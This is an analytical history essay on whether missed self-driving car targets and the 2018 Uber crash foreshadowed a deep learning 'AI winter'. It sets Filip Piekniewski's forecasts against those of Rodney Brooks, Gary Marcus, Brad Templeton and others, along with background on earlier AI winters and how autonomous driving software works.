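# Self-Driving Car Delays as Evidence for a Deep Learning Winter, 2018–2020

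## AI winters, deep learning and how a self-driving car works

An AI winter is a period of several years when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. Between 2018 and 2020, a number of bloggers, researchers and journalists thought one was coming, and their main evidence was trouble with self-driving cars. Companies were missing the dates they had set for driverless taxis. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Progress in machine vision, which the cars need, seemed to have stalled. The AI boom of the 2010s was based largely on deep learning, and self-driving cars were its best-known application, so these writers took the cars' problems as a warning about deep learning and the investment in it.

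### The winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s

An AI winter may mean a fall in funding, interest or research output. Funding is usually considered first, and includes government research budgets, spending on corporate laboratories and venture capital. Interest is vaguer, and historians gauge it by society membership, conference attendance or how often the words "artificial intelligence" appear in print. Research output means papers and doctorates. These measures can diverge, and probably did in the 1970s.

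AI's founders had promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, co-author of some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation within much less than 25 years. The programs of the time followed explicit rules to search for a series of steps that would reach a goal. They did well in tiny artificial worlds, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks, but failed on larger problems. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view, put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are already ten billion possible sequences. In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill,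 Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

In the United States, the change came mostly through new conditions on funding. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, attributes much of it to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, in which Congress barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a direct military use. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research, began to ask for practical results. It had committed $3 million a year to a programme on understanding speech, which it ended after five years without the planned sequel. The best resulting system may well have met the original target, but the researchers and the agency could not agree on whether it had,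 because nobody had settled the details of the test in advance.

Not every historian accepts that the 1970s were an AI winter. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, notes that the AI interest group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. The National Research Council likewise found that DARPA's payments to the three leading university laboratories did not "diminish much" under the stricter regime. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and a few famous laboratories did come under financial pressure, but the 1970s look more like a collapse in Britain and a tightening in the United States than a general freeze.

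The second AI winter, which is undisputed, followed a boom in expert systems. These programs, which companies took up in the early 1980s, apply several hundred or more hand-written rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation claimed that XCON, which configured its computers, and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of Japan's state-backed computing project then led the US government to spend more, and in 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. One of the programme's three showcase projects was a self-driving vehicle for the Army.

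Some researchers were uneasy at once. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel, whose transcript McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, with a worst case for the next five years: Strategic Computing collapses as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the start-ups fail, and researchers rename their projects to escape the stigma. He reported that some people called this the "AI Winter", and he did not think it likely. (Later accounts, such as TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?* from 2018, credit the 1984 warning to Marvin Minsky, who was not on the panel.)

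Expert systems proved brittle because they could not generalise or adapt to new situations, as Melanie Mitchell explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). They were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. General-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the expensive computers built specially for AI software. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing funding towards numerical supercomputing.

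The cuts took a while to reach the research budget. Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, when it reached $274 million, up from $106 million in 1984, according to the National Research Council. But the DARPA budget line containing its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Mentions of AI in English-language print fell for two decades, and by 2010 were less than a third as common as at their peak.

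People who drew on this history after 2018 took from it both the word "winter" and the idea that one failure can spread. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, a comparison of the expert-systems boom with the present one, observes that busts hit research funding and research trends as well as commercial investment. The failure of a flagship product can therefore damage unrelated work. A self-driving vehicle was one of several failures in the 1980s, but DARPA's speech research was going well at the time, and the vehicle work the agency had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

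### Deep learning and the ImageNet result

Some researchers had kept working on neural networks through the slump. The AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s ignored or dismissed this alternative to hand-written rules. Haigh notes in another column for Communications of the ACM that, until recently, these researchers were more likely to call their work machine learning than AI.

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit takes inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as "output the sum if it is positive, otherwise output zero". Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a network with many layers is called deep. For an image, the first inputs are the pixels' brightness values and the final outputs are scores for labels such as "bicycle" or "bus".

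The network's weights start out random, and so do its answers. During training, a program feeds in an example whose correct label is known, measures the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this over millions of examples. Nobody has to write down what a bicycle looks like, which is the great advantage over expert systems, because people cannot state the rules they use to recognise one. Because the network's competence comes from its examples, engineers also have no list of rules to consult when it goes wrong.

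Neural networks had existed for decades without much commercial effect, because they need a great deal of data and computation. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supplied the data. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program scored an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with eight layers and some 60 million weights. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team, which used older methods.

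That gap was significant because the winning error rate had improved by only two or three points the year before. The Toronto group had also trained its network on two graphics cards made for video games, so others could copy the approach cheaply. Very little in the method was specific to photographs, so companies could hope that more data, larger networks and more computing power would also improve speech recognition and translation, and they did. Google bought the trio's tiny company in 2013, and within a few years the large technology firms all had deep learning laboratories.

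The result was encouraging but fell short of what driving requires. The contest task was to name the object in a photograph, and even with five guesses allowed, roughly one image in seven was still misidentified. A car has to locate every object around it in moving traffic and can miss almost none of them.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling down a city street at 50 kilometres an hour, about 14 metres a second, when a cyclist pulls out from between two parked vans 30 metres ahead. On a dry road the car needs about 15 metres to brake to a stop. That leaves 15 metres, or about one second, for the software to react.

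The car has several kinds of sensor because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras capture colour and texture, so they are best for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian or reading a traffic light, but a single camera gives distance only indirectly, and darkness or low sun degrades the picture. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Radar works even in rain or at night, but it gives only a crude outline. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses, and an echo from a cyclist 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. Many thousands of pulses build a three-dimensional cloud of points that shows shape and position precisely. Lidar units were costly in the 2010s, and heavy rain or fog interferes with them. Most developers of robotaxis, which are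 cars for hire with no driver on board, used all three sensors together with a detailed street map made beforehand.

**Perception** is the first main stage of the software. It turns raw measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and velocity. At first the sensors pick up only a front wheel and a forearm beyond the van's bumper. The software has to group these into one object, classify it as a cyclist, and then track it from one sensor reading to the next to work out its speed. It can fail by missing the cyclist, by reporting one where there is only a shadow, or by changing its classification from moment to moment.

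Prediction uses that list to forecast where everything will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The cyclist may cross the lane, swing left and ride along it, or notice the car and stop. The forecast depends heavily on the type that perception assigned to each object, because a cyclist, a pedestrian and a drifting plastic bag move differently, so mistakes in perception carry over into prediction.

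Planning chooses the car's own path. Here the planner might compare braking hard, braking gently and steering around, or changing lanes, judging each for collision risk, legality and comfort. If another car is alongside, the planner rules out steering around. It also cannot brake hard for every uncertain object, because that risks a collision with the car behind. Control then converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor data, so the plan changes as more of the bicycle comes into view.

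In 2018 deep learning was most established in perception, and companies differed in how they built the other stages. Some researchers were already pursuing end-to-end driving instead, in which a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor input directly into a path or control commands.

### Levels of automation and the vocabulary of testing

SAE International, an engineering society, grades automated driving from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering or speed while a person watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within set limits of place and conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe state if it cannot continue. Level 5 removes those limits, so the system can drive everywhere a person could.

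The gap between Levels 4 and 5 causes much confusion. A robotaxi that serves a few sunny suburbs is at Level 4, and so is one that serves ten large cities in snow. A promise of "self-driving cars" could mean either of these or Level 5, so people can disagree about whether it has been kept.

Before a company runs cars with no one at the wheel, it tests them with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and must take over when the system fails. A disengagement is a moment in testing when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. In the example above, a nervous safety driver might brake half a second after the cyclist appears. This counts as a disengagement even if the software was about to brake too, which engineers can find out only by replaying the recorded data in simulation. Disengagement counts therefore include both necessary and precautionary takeovers, and they depend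 on how hard the test route is.

Driverless cars still get help from staff at a distance, which is called remote assistance. The staff usually give advice or confirmation rather than steer. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery lorry might send pictures to an operator, who confirms that it may cross the centre line. Remote assistance can't help when a car has only a second to react to a cyclist, because an operator needs longer than that to look at a screen and answer.

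Testing is mostly for finding edge cases, which are rare situations that the designers or the training data did not cover. For example, a cyclist might be carrying a ladder, towing a second bicycle, or riding the wrong way through roadworks while a police officer waves traffic on. Each edge case may turn up only once in a very long distance, but there are so many kinds that a fleet covering enough ground will meet them constantly. Edge cases were the pessimists' main technical argument, because a neural network is least dependable where it has the fewest training examples. The argument closely resembles the complaint that expert systems were brittle.

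### Why driving stood for deep learning by 2016

DARPA returned to self-driving cars with desert races in 2004 and 2005 and a contest on mock city streets in 2007, and Google hired leading members of the winning teams for the project it started in 2009. Those early cars relied on lidar, maps and a great deal of hand-written software rather than deep learning. Recognising what was in the street remained one of the hard parts, and after 2012 deep learning appeared to be the answer. By the end of 2016 General Motors had bought the start-up Cruise, Uber was carrying passengers in Pittsburgh with safety drivers at the wheel, and Google had turned its project into a separate company, Waymo.

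Other uses of deep learning, such as photo search, speech recognition and ad ranking, reached far more people at the time, but few noticed them because they ran inside products people already had. The National Research Council had similarly found in 1999 that AI's commercial successes were mostly hidden inside larger software systems. A car with an empty driver's seat is easy to notice on a public street. Everyone who drives has some idea of how difficult the task is, the market was enormous, and a failure could kill someone. Executives had also begun to predict when self-driving cars would arrive.

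## Who predicted a winter from self-driving trouble, and what they wrote

The most widely read forecast came from Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher who had doubted self-driving cars on his blog since 2016. He posted *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) on 28 May 2018, ten weeks after the Uber crash. It had well over 100,000 views by 6 June and almost 250,000 by the end of October. VentureBeat (2018) reprinted it with light edits, and Piekniewski says Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC also picked it up.

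Piekniewski knew the technology and had a stake in the argument. In the post he recommended his own Predictive Vision Model, a DARPA-funded alternative to the usual way of training vision networks. By 2021 he was also promoting the cashierless shops of his employer, Accel Robotics, as a more realistic use of AI than self-driving cars.

### The post of May 2018

Piekniewski conceded that nothing looked wrong on the surface. NIPS, the field's main research conference, was still selling out, and Elon Musk was still promising self-driving Teslas. But he thought the behavior of prominent researchers showed trouble. Andrew Ng, a leading promoter of deep learning, had cut his tweeting from 0.8 posts a day in 2016 to 0.26 in the first months of 2018. Yann LeCun had given up running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist, and others were courting governments for grants.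 This is thin evidence. By the same count, Ng's tweeting had dropped to 0.32 a day in 2015 and more than doubled the next year.

Piekniewski gave more weight to a chart of computing power, which he took to show that bigger networks no longer recognised images much better. But he thought self-driving cars had damaged deep learning's reputation most. Nvidia, the chip maker, had promoted end-to-end driving harder than anyone, and he read California's latest test reports as showing that its car could not go ten miles without a disengagement. Tesla's Autopilot still could not stop at an intersection or get round a roundabout, and Musk's promised coast-to-coast drive had not taken place. Musk had told investors in February that progress with neural networks was exponential and would seem negligible for a long time before becoming obvious. Piekniewski found no exponential improvement in the disengagement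 figures.

He wrote that "I don't think there is a single person on Earth who still believes" end-to-end deep learning could solve driving. He added that he could be wrong, and a few paragraphs later he argued partly in favor of the approach. His argument drew on the Uber crash, which he called "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". From the investigators' preliminary report, he concluded that the software had spent long seconds trying to classify what was in front of it when it should simply have avoided a collision. He wrote that a human driver brakes or swerves first and identifies the obstacle afterwards, using a sense of space, speed and motion that evolved long before cars. In his view, engineers neither measure these skills nor train for them because people can't easily put them into words.

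That is an argument for end-to-end driving, which skips the labels, and Piekniewski granted that "in some ways this is the right way to do it". He did not object to learning to drive from raw images, but he rejected the end-to-end training of 2018 because its training signal held too little information. A camera frame may hold a million numbers, while the driver's recorded response may be a single steering angle. A network can learn to produce that angle in many ways, including from accidental cues, such as a shadow that happened to fall wherever the road bent. Piekniewski proposed that the network also predict everything it would sense next, so that it would have to learn how a scene behaves.

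He closed by comparing an AI winter to a stock-market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to date. He had "no idea" how deep it would be or what would follow, only that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". Because he gave no date or depth, no number of good years could prove the forecast wrong.

### How a late car becomes a winter

The May post described deep learning's problems better than it explained how they would lead to a winter. Piekniewski explained this in an addendum of 6 June 2018, written in reply to readers who had objected that deep learning already made money. He agreed that it did in image search, speech recognition and perhaps surveillance, but argued that current income does not decide whether a winter comes. Investors put in money because they expect a future return, and they leave if the returns fall short. An industry that earns a billion dollars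 a year can still crash if its investors expected ten billion.

Piekniewski called autonomous vehicles the "focal point" of AI investment. He also thought them the application least likely to materialise, because they are profitable only if nobody has to sit in the car or steer it remotely. He therefore expected the largest investment to fail and investors to conclude that AI in general had failed them. His argument depends on the share of AI investment that went into cars, but he gave no figure for it. If the share was small, a failure in driving would have to frighten people who had never invested in driving to cause a winter.

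He did expect deaths to frighten investors. He wrote that every death caused by a self-driving car would "cut the number of VC's [venture capitalists] likely to invest in AI by half", and so would every AI start-up that quietly folded. Taken literally, ten such events would leave fewer than one investor in a thousand. Start-ups fold all the time, so he can hardly have meant this, but even as an exaggeration it implies that news of a road death should visibly reduce venture funding for AI of every kind.

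Piekniewski also answered those who pointed out that enthusiasm was as high as ever. He wrote that hype is a lagging indicator. In a market crash, people who overpaid talk up the price while they look for a buyer, and everyone else hears of the crisis only when the buyers run out. He expected seed financing, the first outside money a start-up raises, to dry up long before anyone declared an AI winter. Packed conferences and cheerful press coverage therefore do not count against his forecast. Its most useful test is the record of seed funding.

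Several readers had asked about Waymo, which was already testing cars without safety drivers. Piekniewski replied that it did so in a quiet, slow part of Phoenix with perfect reception for remote monitoring. He argued that even a million such cars would prove nothing about autonomy, because Waymo would run them at a massive loss for as long as Google was willing to pay. He guessed that might be another ten years, unless the cars hit and killed somebody, in which case "they are done". He had thus ruled out in advance a large working fleet, which most people would have accepted as evidence, and instead required that the cars make a profit and run without remote staff.

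Piekniewski's argument links three claims that need separate evidence: that self-driving cars will come late, that deep learning has stalled as a method, and that AI as a whole will lose funding. Cars can be late for reasons that have little to do with neural networks, such as the cost of sensors or the extreme reliability that traffic demands. Deep learning could also stall while cars progressed using lidar, detailed maps and hand-written rules. Funding can fall in a recession without any technical failure, or hold steady after one because investors have found another reason to invest.

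Each missed robotaxi date was direct evidence only that self-driving cars were late. The delays supported claims of a stall in deep learning only if neural networks were what held the cars back, and predictions of a funding collapse only if investors treated self-driving as a test of the rest of the field. Writers in 2018 seldom showed either.

### Updates and dated forecasts, 2018 to 2020

In October 2018 Piekniewski posted *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018), the first of his promised reviews of his earlier claims. Most of it was about delays to self-driving cars. Musk had said the coast-to-coast drive was no longer a priority, and Tesla had taken its "full self-driving" option off the menu, calling it "confusing". Journalists had reported that Waymo's cars struggled with left turns and that Cruise was missing its internal targets, and Uber had slowed its programme. Piekniewski's main evidence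 that deep learning itself had stalled was a tweet by François Chollet, who wrote the popular deep learning library Keras. Chollet thought that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, but that progress was the slowest in five years.

The review contained one new forecast, about "software 2.0", the idea that engineers would increasingly train programs on examples instead of writing them. Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, had been promoting it. Piekniewski compared it with the 1980s hope that computers would program themselves from logical specifications, which had collapsed along with expert systems, and was "pretty certain" that software 2.0 would collapse too. The parallel is loose, since training on examples eliminates hand-written rules.

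The review had said that AI still could not beat an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. On 1 November he added a correction saying that OpenAI had beaten it, using a program that earned rewards for reaching states it could not predict. He took the result as support for his view that prediction was what AI lacked. Someone who doubted that AI had stalled could as easily have taken it as a sign of continued progress.

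Piekniewski (2019) gave the firmest dates a year later in *AI update, late 2019*, responding to Musk's promise of a million self-driving Teslas by 2020. He wrote that there would be "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none through at least 2023. He did not expect "anything really usable by 2025", and said even that date would require a scientific breakthrough. Without one, self-driving cars might remain a "pipe dream for a few decades or more". He allowed for tightly bounded, low-speed local services, such as one on a university campus.

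Piekniewski's reason was still edge cases. Another start-up, Voyage, planned to have its software learn by trial and error in simulation. He thought this hopeless because the cases that matter are the ones nobody anticipated, so nobody can put them in a simulator. In the same update, he gave another reason to expect a winter, one that didn't depend on self-driving cars. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing about tenfold a year while energy efficiency improved ever more slowly, so he expected electricity bills to end the boom. He was just as dismissive of GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating network, which he called another "gibberish manufacturing machine".

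By April 2020 Piekniewski thought the end was close. In *DeflAition* (Piekniewski, 2020) he called it an open secret that deep learning was not going to be enough for self-driving cars. Waymo's valuation had fallen from $175 billion to $105 billion to $30 billion, and he predicted, half in jest, that it would reach zero by 2021 at the latest. More seriously, he said he would not be surprised if the recent funding rounds of Waymo and Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, were the last big ones in the business for a long time. The pandemic had begun, and he now thought the winter might come faster and reach far beyond AI. The pandemic also made his original theory harder to test, because if AI funding had fallen in 2020, the virus would have explained it at least as well as the trouble with self-driving cars.

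### What Piekniewski wrote after 2020

In *Ai mid 2021*, published in May, Piekniewski (2021) recalled predicting that an abrupt end to self-driving dreams would finish off the deep learning boom. He admitted that this was taking longer than he had expected, but he was "still pretty convinced". He thought the driving bubble was deflating but was not yet "a total bust". He described Waymo as unable to grow beyond a few suburbs because its cars needed very precise maps, good weather and a lot of maintenance. He judged them safer than Teslas running test versions of Tesla's self-driving software. He conceded that lidar would make Teslas much safer, but argued that knowing the shape of a scene is different from knowing who in it is likely to move and why.

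He generalised the point that December in *Farcical Self-Delusion* (Piekniewski, 2021). He argued that deep learning assumes a category such as "pedestrian" forms a compact cluster of examples, which a fixed model can approximate. He thought this assumption was fundamentally wrong. If the examples are instead scattered thinly over a huge range, more data will always leave out important cases. His argument gives a reason to expect driving to be very hard for this kind of system, but no way to predict when investors will lose patience.

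In April 2023, after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, Piekniewski (2023) claimed a good deal less in *Ai Reflections* than he had in 2018. He wrote that GPT-4 was "much better" at mathematics and logic than its predecessor, although he suspected hidden add-ons. He also thought language models showed how powerful it is to train a network to predict what comes next, the principle he had wanted to apply to vision. He still considered them unreliable because they learn correlations without mechanisms, and because an average score hides the occasional ridiculous mistake. He called self-driving cars "a very limited, geofenced demo", meaning that they worked only inside a mapped boundary. He put total spending on AI at $100 billion or more, and wrote that "time will tell" whether the period would be remembered as a second industrial revolution or a "massive misallocation of capital".

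That October, Piekniewski changed his argument about cars from feasibility to usefulness. In *The Church of AGI* (Piekniewski, 2023) he complained that self-driving would do nothing for congestion, fares or travel times even if it worked, and that the money would have been better spent on railways. He also called the autonomous vehicle "non-existent", although Waymo was then selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

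As of July 2026, the newest AI post on Piekniewski's blog was *Singularity missed* (Piekniewski, 2024), from November 2024. In it, he judged that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing power against animal brains was at least 23 years off. His index of AI posts lists none titled as a retraction. He had revised the timing of his prediction in 2021 and his opinion of language models in 2023, but kept his opinion of self-driving cars.

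### Marcus and the press

In 2018 Piekniewski most admired the researcher Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University whose essay *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* had appeared that January. Marcus was one of the main people quoted in *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, which The Verge published in July. He argued there that deep learning generalises well when a new example falls among those it has already seen, which he called interpolation. A network trained on many ocelots, for example, can easily recognise a new photograph of one. He said nobody knew how much of driving was like that and how much consisted of surprises, and he compared driverless cars to a scientific experiment whose answer was unknown.

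The Verge reported that self-driving cars might take years or decades longer than companies said, and linked this to a winter by describing Marcus as braced for a painful correction in expectations. That is milder than Piekniewski's forecast, because a correction could wipe out companies that had bet on full autonomy without affecting the rest of AI, and self-driving, as an experiment with an unknown outcome, could still succeed.

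In August 2018, Popular Science brought the argument to a general readership with *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. The magazine listed the target dates for self-driving cars set by Musk (2018), General Motors (2019) and Ford (2021), and judged all of them increasingly unlikely. It suggested that breaking these promises could have serious consequences for the field because the companies had made them in public. It also mentioned the death in Arizona and cited Piekniewski for the view that deep learning had slowed. The article moves from late cars to a stalled method to a winter within a few sentences, and gives evidence only for the dates.

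The tone was cooler by January 2020, when the BBC ran *Are we on the cusp of an AI winter?* Researchers told it that companies had oversold AI in the 2010s and that the field was entering a new phase. Marcus said there was a growing realisation that current techniques could go only so far. But billions were still going into AI, and several of the researchers thought "winter" was the wrong word. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, preferred "AI autumn". The phrase describes slower progress and lower expectations without a collapse in funding. In the same month Mind Matters (2020), a commentary site, listed headlines, several of them about disappointing self-driving cars, and concluded that neither an AI winter nor a robot takeover was coming.

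### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks had separated these matters before any of the others wrote. Brooks is a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, nearly three months before the Uber crash, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years, and was still doing so in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). Each prediction has a label such as "NET" ("no earlier than") or "BY" ("no later than"), so readers can check whether it was right.

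Brooks expected self-driving cars to arrive slowly, and he gave dates for specific stages of deployment. He predicted that a driverless taxi service in a major American city that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere, even if only within a restricted area, would not arrive before 2032. He expected simpler services, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day, roughly a decade sooner. He could therefore turn out too pessimistic about one stage and right about another.

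Brooks listed his predictions for deep learning separately from those for self-driving cars, and none of them depended on what happened to the cars. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Venture capitalists would work out, no earlier than 2021, that a start-up needed more than an existing business plus deep learning. A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He thus expected an ordinary turnover of methods and forecast no general withdrawal of money from AI.

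Opinion on self-driving cars moved quickly towards Brooks's view. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), he noted that scepticism about the promised dates was "becoming the common wisdom". Brooks (2021) observed that some predictions that had sounded far off in 2018 now looked more like "of course". In another of his yearly reviews, he complained that companies' press releases about driverless cars left out the employee in the passenger seat or the chase car, and he gave reporters nine questions to ask. Anyone checking these forecasts needs the answers, because a car with an attendant ready to press a stop button does not meet the definition of a robotaxi.

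Some of the forecasts can be checked much more precisely than others. Brooks gave a year and described the service, while Piekniewski gave exact dates for Tesla but no date for the winter.

| Author | Date | Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | No driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | The year in which such a service opens, with no staff on board |
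| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | Investors learn, in 2021 or later, that deep learning alone does not make a business | What venture capitalists fund, and on what terms |
| Piekniewski | 28 May 2018 | An AI winter is coming, date and depth unknown | A fall in AI funding and interest lasting several years |
| Piekniewski | 28 May 2018 | Hardly anyone still believes that end-to-end deep learning can solve driving | Whether developers go on building such systems, and how well the cars drive |
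| Piekniewski | 6 June 2018 | Each death that a self-driving car causes halves the number of venture investors likely to fund AI | The number of active AI investors before and after each death |
| Piekniewski | 6 June 2018 | Seed funding dries up long before the hype does | The order in which early-stage funding and publicity fall |
| Piekniewski | 6 June 2018 | Waymo is finished if its cars hit and kill someone | Whether Waymo keeps operating after such a death |
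| Marcus, in The Verge | July 2018 | Full autonomy may be far off, and a painful correction in expectations may follow | Launch dates for driverless services, and AI investment during the delay |
| Popular Science | August 2018 | Missed public deadlines for cars may do serious harm to AI as a field | Funding for AI work unrelated to driving after the deadlines pass |
| Piekniewski | November 2019 | No fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none through at least 2023 | Teslas on public roads with no human fallback |
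| Piekniewski | November 2019 | Without a scientific breakthrough, only slow and tightly bounded driverless services for decades | The speed, area and number of rides of commercial services |
| BBC, quoting Sharkey | January 2020 | An "AI autumn" rather than a winter | Slower progress and lower expectations, without a collapse in funding |
| Piekniewski | April 2020 | The latest Waymo and Pony.ai rounds may be the last big ones for a long time | Later funding rounds of robotaxi companies |

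## Replies made at the time

Piekniewski's post of May 2018 set off arguments on Hacker News, Reddit and Twitter within days, and people kept answering forecasts like his for more than two years. Few defended the robotaxi dates. Most accepted that the cars were late but denied that AI as a whole was in trouble. Nearly all worked in AI or wrote about self-driving cars, so they had an interest in the answer. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a website on which researchers explain their field, published a conversation among seven researchers about whether another winter was coming. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol remarked, "I guess we are a biased crowd," after hearing mostly cheerful answers.

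### Deep learning already made money

The reply that Piekniewski called the "main line of defense" was that this time AI had real applications and brought in profit. The fullest version is *AI Winter Sets In* (2019), a Halloween piece in The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's teaching company deeplearning.ai. The piece conceded that self-driving cars' difficulty with classifying images and making decisions might discredit the entire field. But it saw "little sign of impending winter", because AI was earning enough to pay for continued investment and AI research relied less than ever on government and institutional money.

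The point about government money is the stronger of the two. By 2019, a few officials in London and Washington could no longer set the field back by changing their minds, as they could in the 1970s. But a corporate laboratory depends on its parent company's willingness to keep funding it. The newsletter's own example was DeepMind, which had cost Alphabet $570 million as of 2018. Some observers had warned that the expense could shake confidence across the industry.

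Michael Littman of Brown University told AIhub that he worried less about a winter than he once had, because large-scale use protected AI against the worst outcomes. In the same conversation, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University relayed a colleague in industry's explanation of why deep learning could be profitable while self-driving cars were late. When deep learning came to speech recognition, Google's engineers had 20 years of experience with speech signals and could add a network to software that already worked. Managers then asked for self-driving cars, a problem their engineers had never handled, with no such software to build on. If that is right, the delays mostly reflect how much engineers had to build around the networks. The colleague still doubted that corporate funding cycles would last long enough for the work to succeed.

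An engineer described working on driver assistance for a German car industry supplier in *Your views on "A.I winter" warnings appearing online* (2019), a thread on the forum of the fast.ai deep learning course. The supplier's vision system relied on hand-crafted features and had taken a team years to make. The engineer wrote that a far simpler neural network, built in a few months, left it "for dead", but expected adoption to take a long time, as it had with databases, which many offices still barely used. On that view, most of the revenue was still to come.

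Piekniewski had already replied that current income is irrelevant if investors have paid for much more. He added that the applications people kept citing were almost three years old, and that a session on deep learning applications at a recent research conference in Sydney had been "superbly underwhelming". In October 2018 he discussed Ng's new industrial inspection venture, which had shown a network spotting a faulty solder joint. Piekniewski, who had worked for an electronics inspection company, said its machines already built a three-dimensional model of a circuit board and checked every joint within fractions of a second. He expected deep learning to face the same competition in many industries that already had well-tuned software.

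His experience and the German engineer's support opposite conclusions, and each comes from one person in one trade. Fournier-Viger, a professor of computer science, took a position between them in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?* in late 2018. He agreed with Piekniewski that return on investment would decide the matter, and he found plenty of hype, including talk of replacing radiologists and a Bing chatbot that seemed hardly smarter than those of the 1990s. Yet he expected a "soft winter" at most. None of these writers tried to show how much AI spending came from the profits of firms already using it and how much from outsiders waiting for a return, which would have been necessary to settle the dispute.

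### Waymo had been left out

Readers also complained that the May post had discussed Uber, Tesla and Nvidia but ignored Waymo, which they considered furthest ahead. Piekniewski was unimpressed by Waymo's plan to buy up to 60,000 vans, since it had no fixed timetable and Uber had ordered 20,000 Volvos the year before. He noted that the cars Waymo was testing without safety drivers kept to 25 miles an hour or less. By October he agreed that Waymo was "probably the most advanced in this game", but he thought it was far from serious deployment and even further from a profitable one. He cited a press report in which someone familiar with the company said that on some days the cars needed no human help, and on others "the edge cases are endless".

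The best-informed case for Waymo came from Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's car project in its early years. His *Robocar year in review for 2018*, on Robohub, called 2018 a year of much progress. Templeton ranked Waymo's failure to launch a proper commercial service as the year's second biggest story, after the Uber death, but argued that the public had misunderstood the plan. Waymo and many others had always meant to begin with a small set of easy streets and add more over time. Level 5 was not on "any serious roadmap", so they had not missed a target by failing to reach it. Musk had set that target, and Templeton called such predictions irresponsible.

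A year later, Templeton's *Robocars 2019 Year In Review* (2020) named Waymo's growing use of cars with no company staff on board as the top story. Templeton reasoned that a large company's engineers and lawyers would hardly have accepted the liability for an empty driver's seat without great confidence in the system. He wrote that nobody else was "even close". Such approval is better evidence than a press release because the company pays if it is wrong. However, it covers only the streets and speeds that the lawyers approved, and outsiders could not see the safety data behind the decision.

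Templeton also distrusted some of the people who confirmed the bad news. In January 2019 the German technology blog neunetz (2019) quoted his remark that big car companies "would not mind a slowdown at all" and would happily support the story of a winter whether or not it was true. Robotaxis threatened their business, and a slower pace gave them time. A car maker's executive admitting that driving had proved harder than expected was therefore weaker evidence than it sounded.

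Templeton and Piekniewski disagreed outright about the effect of deaths. Sceptics had long told Templeton that the first death would end the whole project. He wrote in Robohub that the Uber crash had increased public distrust and stopped Uber's own programme, but that its overall effect "still seems modest". He expected the public to be much less forgiving of the next one. His account counts against Piekniewski's claim that each death would halve the number of investors willing to back AI, though Templeton gave an impression and did not count investors.

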